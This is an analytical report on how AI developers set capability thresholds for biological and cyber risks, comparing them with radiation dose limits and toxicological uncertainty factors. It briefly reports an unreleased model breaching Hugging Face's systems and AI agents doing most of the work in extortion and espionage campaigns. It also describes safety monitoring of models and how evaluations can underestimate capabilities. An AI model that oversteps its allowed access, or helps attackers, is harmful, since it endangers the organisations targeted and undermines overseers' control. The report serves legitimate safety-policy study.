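Google uses "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds set below the critical level. An alert is supposed to come early enough that the model will not reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it to be still far from the critical level, the company may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from relaxing the standard because the framework does not give the scores.

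Tests that can only rule out a capability become less useful as models improve, because a model that does well on all of them could be above or below the threshold. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic no longer tries to specify the tests in advance. It says it cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety.

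### When "cannot rule out" is enough

Companies need a rule for cases where tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants weaker safeguards. This approach resembles the benchmark dose method in toxicology, where a weak study leads to a stricter limit.

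OpenAI applied the rule to cyberattacks in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, after more tests and more than three weeks of this extra monitoring, it concluded that Astra had reached the level. *Path to Astra* reports that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

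OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that included a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, stricter isolation of research computers, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI made these decisions partly because a different unreleased model of its own had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode therefore does not show what the threshold would have achieved by itself.

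It also exposed a gap in the framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI had defined the Critical capability level but had not yet specified how it would respond when a model reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework once models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement.

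### What follows when a model can help build a weapon?

The companies have described their safeguards for the lower biological threshold in more detail. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also controls which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, pays people who find ways around them, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenAI requires security controls, and it also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

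Google recommends a level of security designed to resist insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Before releasing the model to the public, it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level, with lighter requirements, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

A company may release a model that reaches a capability threshold once it judges the safeguards adequate, so these thresholds resemble the NRC's proposed graded approach to radiation doses more than the ICRP's dose limit.

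The consequences of crossing a threshold can also depend on other companies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the higher biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

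Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether the remaining risk of its own is acceptable. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. Radiation planners do the opposite when they use dose constraints to leave room for other sources. Google's reasoning has some merit because an attacker may need only one model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them. Anthropic allows similar arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

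### The frameworks against the four links

The table checks the biological thresholds for the four links of a fully justified surrogate threshold, with measurement and consequence on separate rows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | No figure | A severity (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses) but no probability | An "acceptable level", with no figure |
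| Model from capability to harm | Argued in regular risk reports | Threat scenarios and estimates, but no figures in the framework | Threat scenarios, plus a safety case at the critical level |
| Number | None fixed in advance | Test scores fixed in advance but not given in the framework | Alert thresholds, not given in the framework |
| Measurement | Tests and other evidence chosen for each model | Tests, then expert judgement | Tests, then expert judgement |
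| Consequence | Named protections | Safeguards matched to the tier | Recommended security level and a review before release |

OpenAI comes closest to stating a tolerable risk, but it gives a severity and no probability. The framework does not indicate whether a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people would be too high, or a 1 in a million chance. The severity figure also seems to have had little influence on the threshold. OpenAI's other framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, yet it describes the novice threshold in the same words. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from the harm it wanted to prevent, a hundredfold difference in the financial figure should have changed that description.

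All three companies have some model of how capabilities lead to harm. Google identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities needed for one of them. This explains why Google includes a capability, but not how much the probability of an attack would rise if a model had it. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and severity of harm from biological weapons. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering the risk that remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic makes the clearest commitment of the three to publish its reasoning, although its policy does not require a numerical conclusion.

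Each company makes the final decision by judgement. OpenAI calls it a "holistic judgment", and Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The ICRP also relied on judgement when it chose a limit of 20 mSv a year, but it published the risk at several doses, so critics could examine its choice. Critics can't examine an AI threshold in the same way without a published relationship between capability and harm.

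Outside review could partly make up for this. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself trigger a full external review, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower tier but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

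### Why developers prefer capabilities to risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, justifies this approach by arguing that developers can test capabilities now, while estimates of risk are still unreliable.

The uncertainty returns when a company has to decide where to set a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. Google, for example, allows a release only if safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, which requires some judgement of how likely the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to examine. The toxicologists' factor of 100 also contains an implicit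 choice about how much risk to accept.

### What the law asks for

The EU, California and New York all require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but let them choose their own thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under its safety chapter, they must give the AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and include a safety margin. The code does not set a maximum probability of harm or specify which capabilities put a model in each tier.

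California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify models capable of causing a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027.

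SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write cautiously, because it is easier to show that a developer ignored an exact test score it published than that it failed to take "appropriate" measures. The legal duty may also apply to a different document from the one in which a company sets its more ambitious goals. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and EU rules while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach.

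A radiation regulator such as the NRC chooses the limit and then checks whether companies stay below it. AI regulators currently check whether a company has a limit and follows it. This improves on voluntary promises, but a company could comply with a threshold that is too high.

### How do the frameworks score?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues of the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and published quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

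Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. The researchers found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any measurable condition. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
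| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance and turning it into thresholds, because no company does it well by these criteria. Part of the difference may be that companies can borrow ways of organising decisions from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

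The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague document would do badly. They also depend partly on the scorers' judgement, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google's latest revision. Some established regulators would probably struggle on the same test. EPA's reference doses, for instance, have no binding figure for an "appreciable" risk. Low scores are therefore evidence that outsiders cannot check whether the thresholds are strict enough, but they don't establish that the thresholds are too lax.

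*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a more favourable picture based on a simpler count. It found conditions for halting development plans in 8 of 12 company policies and commitments on how often to run tests in 9. The two results are compatible, because a policy can state a condition for halting too vaguely for anyone to know when it applies. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause.

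### What do experts want from a threshold?

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements. About 71% of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers outside that network. Of the 166 who took part, 116 completed the survey.

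In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants generally agreed that a threshold should be justified, enforceable by governments and open to verification by outsiders, but they did not agree on how to justify specific thresholds. The survey's options for justifying a capability threshold included threat models, experiments that measure uplift in human volunteers, and a risk threshold. Its options for justifying a risk threshold included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, public preferences and comparisons with other industries.

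Companies are harder to blame for not following an accepted method when there is no agreement on one, but they should still explain the method they chose. Participants also worried that conflicts of interest might lead companies to underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold.

The survey may overstate support for thresholds. It never asked directly whether they were a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. Some participants still doubted that thresholds were suitable, because capabilities and risks are hard to measure. Participants agreed more broadly on who should set thresholds. They generally wanted several groups involved, and did not think that companies or governments should decide alone.

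## Can a capability threshold be derived from a tolerable risk, as a dose limit was?

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers should set capability thresholds by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. First, a regulator or company decides how much extra risk of some harm it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from what an AI model can do to the harm. The risk model shows the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and which safeguards would bring it back down. After that, the developer mainly tests for that ability. US nuclear regulators already use risk goals in a similar way when they decide whether power plants need new safety requirements.

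The method would fill a gap in the companies' frameworks. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and rarely asked how likely that was. Fixing the tolerable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Cyberattacks and biological weapons can both kill people and cause financial losses, so a company could set its thresholds for both at the same level of risk.

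Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the threshold but not determine it. A company could keep a threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability was very beneficial. The ICRP also refused to let a calculation settle its dose limits. Such discretion is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning that the method is supposed to prevent.

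### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a terrorist attack that kills thousands of people, and a regulator will tolerate an extra 1 in 10,000 from a new AI model. If *B* is the baseline chance and *R* is the tolerable increase, the model may multiply the chance of an attack by at most:

1 + *R*/*B* = 1 + (1/10,000 ÷ 1/10,000) = 2

The capability threshold should therefore be the level that would double the chance of an attack. But the baseline chance is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold changes a great deal.

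| Baseline chance per year | Largest permitted multiple |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

A model that triples the chance of an attack far exceeds the limit in the first row but is well within the limit in the last.

The regulator can't avoid this problem by limiting the multiple directly. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ICRP had a similar difficulty when it applied results from Japanese survivors to countries with different natural cancer rates, but it could look those rates up.

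The tolerable risk is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. British authorities treated a risk of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, so the invented tolerance is lenient.

The scope of a limit also matters. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of about 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If ten AI models could each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, together they would add about 1 in 1,000.

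### Estimates for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through most of this calculation with real estimates. The paper considers the threat of an individual or very small group making a virus and starting an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make a virus, and what share could carry out an attack without being stopped. Righetti then multiplies these figures by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.

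Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that these graduates are less likely to attempt an attack than the biology PhDs who could already do it.

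The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

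### From a test result to a risk

A developer still has to know what a test result implies about the chance of an attack. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use the AI models of summer 2025, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is weak evidence about today's much more capable models.

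In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, given different results from a repeat of the trial. The outbreak could be accidental or deliberate, but had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

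These three points lie close to a straight line, on which each extra percentage point of laboratory success adds about 0.02 percentage points of annual risk. This is the nearest thing in AI to the ICRP's 5% per sievert. With the tolerance from the invented example, 1 in 10,000 or 0.01%, the calculation is the same as for a dose limit:

0.01% ÷ 0.02% per point = 0.5 points

If 5% of novices succeed without AI, the threshold would be 5.5% with it. But a trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference at the usual 5% significance level. Radiation researchers have the same difficulty at 1 mSv.

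The line also depends on opinions. Before they knew the results of the trial, the same forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, and the virologists among them had expected 40%. Learning the true figure lowered their median forecast of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Under the invented tolerance, a model could triple the risk if it started at 0.005%, but could raise it only to 1.01% if it started at 1%.

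The table compares the estimates, which cover slightly different events.

| Source | Assumed ability | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 10% more graduates can make a virus, and AI helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | Several abilities, including matching top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
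| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices with AI complete the laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a broad range instead of a clear line. The range here is broad, but it can still rule out some thresholds. Every row adds at least 0.4 percentage points, or 40 times the invented tolerance. If the estimates are even roughly right, a developer with that tolerance who waited for any of these results before adding safeguards would have waited too long. The ICRP's figures likewise ruled out 50 mSv a year for workers without singling out 20.

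### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can start from records of real ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, they estimated:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

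They first estimated each factor assuming attackers got no real help from AI. They then took increasingly difficult tasks from two standard tests of hacking ability and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve them. Finally, they ran simulations to combine the answers and their uncertainties into a range for the total loss.

The second step requires many judgements. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate the experts. In the one scenario that both assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the AI's.

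The models estimated higher losses with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, AI appeared to reduce losses, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than in the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree, which is harder with a phrase like "significant help".

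The tests are another weakness. Neither covers social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, so the researchers had to infer that ability from hacking puzzles.

### How far does the comparison with dose hold?

AI risk researchers have no data comparable to those on the atomic bomb survivors. Nuclear engineers, however, learned to estimate the risk of catastrophic reactor accidents even though few had occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke such accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Righetti and Murray use the same approach. It works less well for AI because engineers can list and test a reactor's parts, but nobody can list every way to misuse a general-purpose model. Righetti's evidence is weakest on how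 many people would attempt an attack, which cannot be tested in a laboratory.

Cybercrime may eventually supply something like a cohort. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent in 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. But incident records often omit AI's role, and as more attackers rely on AI, researchers will have no unexposed group left for comparison.

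Dose is a single number, while a model has many abilities. Effective dose combines several quantities by adding them, but the chances of completing each step of an attack multiply. A model that gives excellent laboratory advice may therefore add little risk if its users cannot plan an attack or don't want to. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the share of graduates who could make a virus, to 10%, and below 33,000 when Righetti raised only the share who would try, to one in a million. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000. Developers can set thresholds for combinations of abilities, as Righetti does, but they then have to estimate how the abilities interact. Ten factors in a risk model form 45 pairs, and most current risk models assume that the factors are independent.

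Attackers, unlike radiation, also adapt to defences. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. Researchers can update their estimates, as the ICRP did in 1990 and 2007, but they would have to do so much more often. *Toward Risk Thresholds*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, recommends Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each factor depends on other factors and can be updated with new evidence. These networks can include defences, but in their standard form they cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. A threshold derived from such a model should therefore have an expiry date.

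Some specialists doubt that anyone should calculate terrorism risks this way. Righetti reports that the usual advice from this debate is to keep the models simple and combine them with qualitative evidence about the threat.

Safeguards further complicate the link between ability and harm. In the invented example, the tolerance allows the model to at most double the chance of an attack. If safeguards prevented nine-tenths of the added risk, a model that would multiply the chance by 11 without them would still be within the tolerance. But if someone stole that model and removed the safeguards, the added risk would rise to ten times the tolerance. Lead shielding can fail too, but a radiation worker's badge measures the dose that gets through. The practical answer is to derive the threshold for a model without safeguards and assess the safeguards separately. Righetti and Murray both make their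 estimates for models without working ones, which suits a threshold meant to trigger safeguards.

The harm is also distributed differently over time. If a million people each receive 1 mSv, the linear model implies about 50 fatal cancers, spread over decades. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people also means 50 expected deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies. Decades without an attack would therefore provide little evidence about whether the estimated probability was right, and if it was too low, the first clear evidence could be an attack.

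Limits on industrial disasters are a better precedent here than dose limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material below 1 in a million. The French figure for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the US one. Regulators set these limits directly on the probability of a rare event and accept that they must rely on models to check them.

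### Who should choose the tolerable risk?

If an AI model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the victims might never have used the model, while its developer would have earned money from it. People who live near a nuclear plant are in a similar position, which is one reason why the plant's owner does not choose the public dose limit. Behrens and Özcan, of the International Center for Future Generations, compared AI with the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries. In all four, governments decide what level of risk is acceptable, companies have to prove that they meet it, and inspectors check. AI companies choose the level themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call "an inversion" of normal practice, and the newest AI laws still let them do so.

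Their comparison gives weaker support for deriving every threshold from a number. The four industries are more alike in who decides than in how they decide. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, relies less on numerical limits than on each operator's case that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set a tolerable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the public should deliberate democratically about how much harm to human life is acceptable. Companies could still underestimate their risks to stay below a government's limit, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use different assessors for each stage of an attack. An assessor who estimates only how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen,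 for example, has less influence over the final risk estimate.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together nuclear, aviation and AI specialists to discuss these questions at the 2025 AI Action Summit. The OECD's account of the session has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants objected that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that it has few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate. They also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

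Radiation specialists set dose limits decades before they had a risk coefficient, so AI regulators need not wait for a mature science before setting their own limits. But the specialists did not derive those early limits from a tolerable risk of cancer.

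## Could AI thresholds use uncertainty factors?

Toxicologists began dividing animal doses by 100 because they had to set limits without data on human harm. AI developers are in a similar position. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), numerical estimates of AI risk often come from experts rather than historical data. An uncertainty factor would let a developer set a threshold without estimating the probability of an attack. The developer would decide what level of ability is dangerous, then require safeguards at, say, a quarter or a tenth of that level.

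### When a test finds no dangerous help

If novices do no better at laboratory work with an AI model than without it, the result resembles a NOAEL, the highest dose at which a study found no harm. As with a NOAEL, a small study can easily miss an effect. Active Site's trial had only 153 novices, and 5.2% succeeded with AI compared with 6.6% without, or about four people compared with five if the groups were equal in size. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13%, about 70% of the time.

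The trial's result is compatible with AI raising the success rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. If we fit a straight line through Parry and colleagues' forecasts, an increase of 6.5 points would add about 0.13 percentage points to the annual risk of a major outbreak, which is 13 times the invented tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The trial is not evidence that AI helped that much, but a developer who reads "no significant help" as "no help" could overlook a risk of that size.

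Toxicologists allow for several gaps between a NOAEL and a safe human dose. Each has a rough counterpart in AI testing.

| Toxicologists allow for | AI developers would allow for |
|---|---|
| Differences between animals and people | Differences between tests and real use |
| Unusually sensitive people | Unusually skilled users |
| Studies that covered only part of a lifetime | Later improvement through new tools or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
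| Missing or weak studies | Weak attempts to draw out what the model can do |

### How large are the gaps?

AI often performs worse in real use than tests suggest, which is reassuring. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench, a test based on repairs to real software. In Active Site's trial, about a fifth as many novices succeeded with AI as forecasters had expected. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

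On this evidence alone, the factor for real use might be below 1, as it can be in toxicology when people are less sensitive than rats. But the coding result is a poor guide to how much models would help attackers, because the maintainers rejected changes for low quality and for breaking their projects' conventions, while a criminal only needs code that works. Models' weak judgement is more relevant, since planning an attack also involves choices that no automatic test can score.

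Weak testing is dangerous because it underestimates what a model can do. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse harmful requests could fail a test even if it had the ability being tested. Its 2025 policy therefore called for tests on models without such training, and for testers to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. A developer can measure the underestimate by testing one model twice, first with its routine method and then with the best methods available. If the model manages two-hour tasks in the first test and six-hour tasks in the second, the routine method needs an uncertainty factor of 3.

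Unusually skilled users are harder to study. A trial's average can hide a few people who gain far more than the rest, and in a group of 77, the most skilled 1% is less than one person. Researchers would need a much larger trial or a separate trial of people chosen for their skill at using AI.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included headroom for later improvement, in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing. Anthropic did not specify how much, and acknowledged that "estimating these future effects is very difficult given the state of research today". Its 2023 policy had instead set a budget, counting a model as having a dangerous ability if further work costing less than 1% of the training cost could bring that ability out. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. A budget is easy to apply, but $1 million will buy more improvement as techniques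 get better.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy also contained something close to an uncertainty factor. The company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that any model that failed them was at least a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that fell just short of passing could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level, which would allow training to continue while the tests ran.

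This buffer had a clear justification, because Anthropic chose its size to exceed the interval between tests. It mainly covered the risk of overshooting during training, while the 1% budget covered improvements after training.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods could become outdated, and it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the size of the buffer. The replacement, as described in the 2025 version, was a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next assessment. It would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach that threshold. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could also limit further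 training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

Immature science is not a strong argument against uncertainty factors. Toxicologists needed a default because their science was immature, and Lehman and Fitzhugh had no mature science of species differences when they proposed a factor of 100. The concern about outdated methods is more persuasive, since a sixfold buffer offers little protection if a new technique changes how test results relate to computing power. But outsiders can check a number more easily than an informal forecast.

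### The EU's safety margin

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to allow for uncertainty in three areas:

- **The model.** Its abilities may improve after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
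- **The safeguards.** People may find ways to get around them or turn them off.

These requirements account for much of what the uncertainty factors do, and they add an allowance for failed safeguards, which a reference dose lacks. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold.

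The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Either a twofold or a tenfold margin could comply if the developer argued well enough that it was appropriate. Raman and colleagues likewise recommend "adequate margins of safety", and Stelling and colleagues want margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. To turn such advice into a number, a developer first needs a scale on which to set the margin.

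### What is a tenth of an ability?

Dividing a 10 mg dose by an uncertainty factor of ten gives a limit of 1 mg, but doing the same to a test score may not give a meaningful threshold. If a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a multiple-choice biology test, dividing by ten sets the threshold at 8%. With four options per question, a model that knows no biology would exceed that threshold by guessing at random, which gives a score of about 25%.

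Three other quantities have a true zero and can be divided sensibly:

- **Training compute.** Developers can divide it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger.
- **Cost of an attack.** If an attack costs $1 million without AI and a developer considers a model dangerous once it cuts the cost to $50,000, a factor of 4 sets the trigger at $200,000. Estimating these costs is difficult, but Anthropic already uses a cost ratio elsewhere. One test in its threshold for automated research is whether models could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost.
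- **Task length.** METR times how long people take to complete tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

Even on these scales, equal ratios may not represent equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 10 would give much less protection at the lower end of the scale. Toxicology has a similar problem, because the protection from a given factor depends on how steeply harm rises with dose (*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*).

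The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning tasks and has AI models estimate how long people would need. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks. A rule that sets a trigger in hours must therefore specify the tasks. Since both sets concern computing, neither would suit a threshold for biological weapons.

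### A margin that runs out

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous once it can complete 8-hour tasks, and applies a factor of 4:

8 hours ÷ 4 = 2 hours

The developer must have its safeguards ready when a model reaches 2-hour tasks. Two doublings separate 2 hours from 8, so if task length doubles every four months, newer models will use up the margin in eight months. In general:

months of margin = doubling time × log₂(factor)

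METR's original 2025 study put the doubling time at about seven months. Newsroom America's report on the November 2026 update gives four months for the earlier plot and says some abilities are still improving exponentially. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. The table shows how long a margin would last at each rate.

| Doubling time | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
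|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 4.8 months | 10 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 23 months | 47 months |

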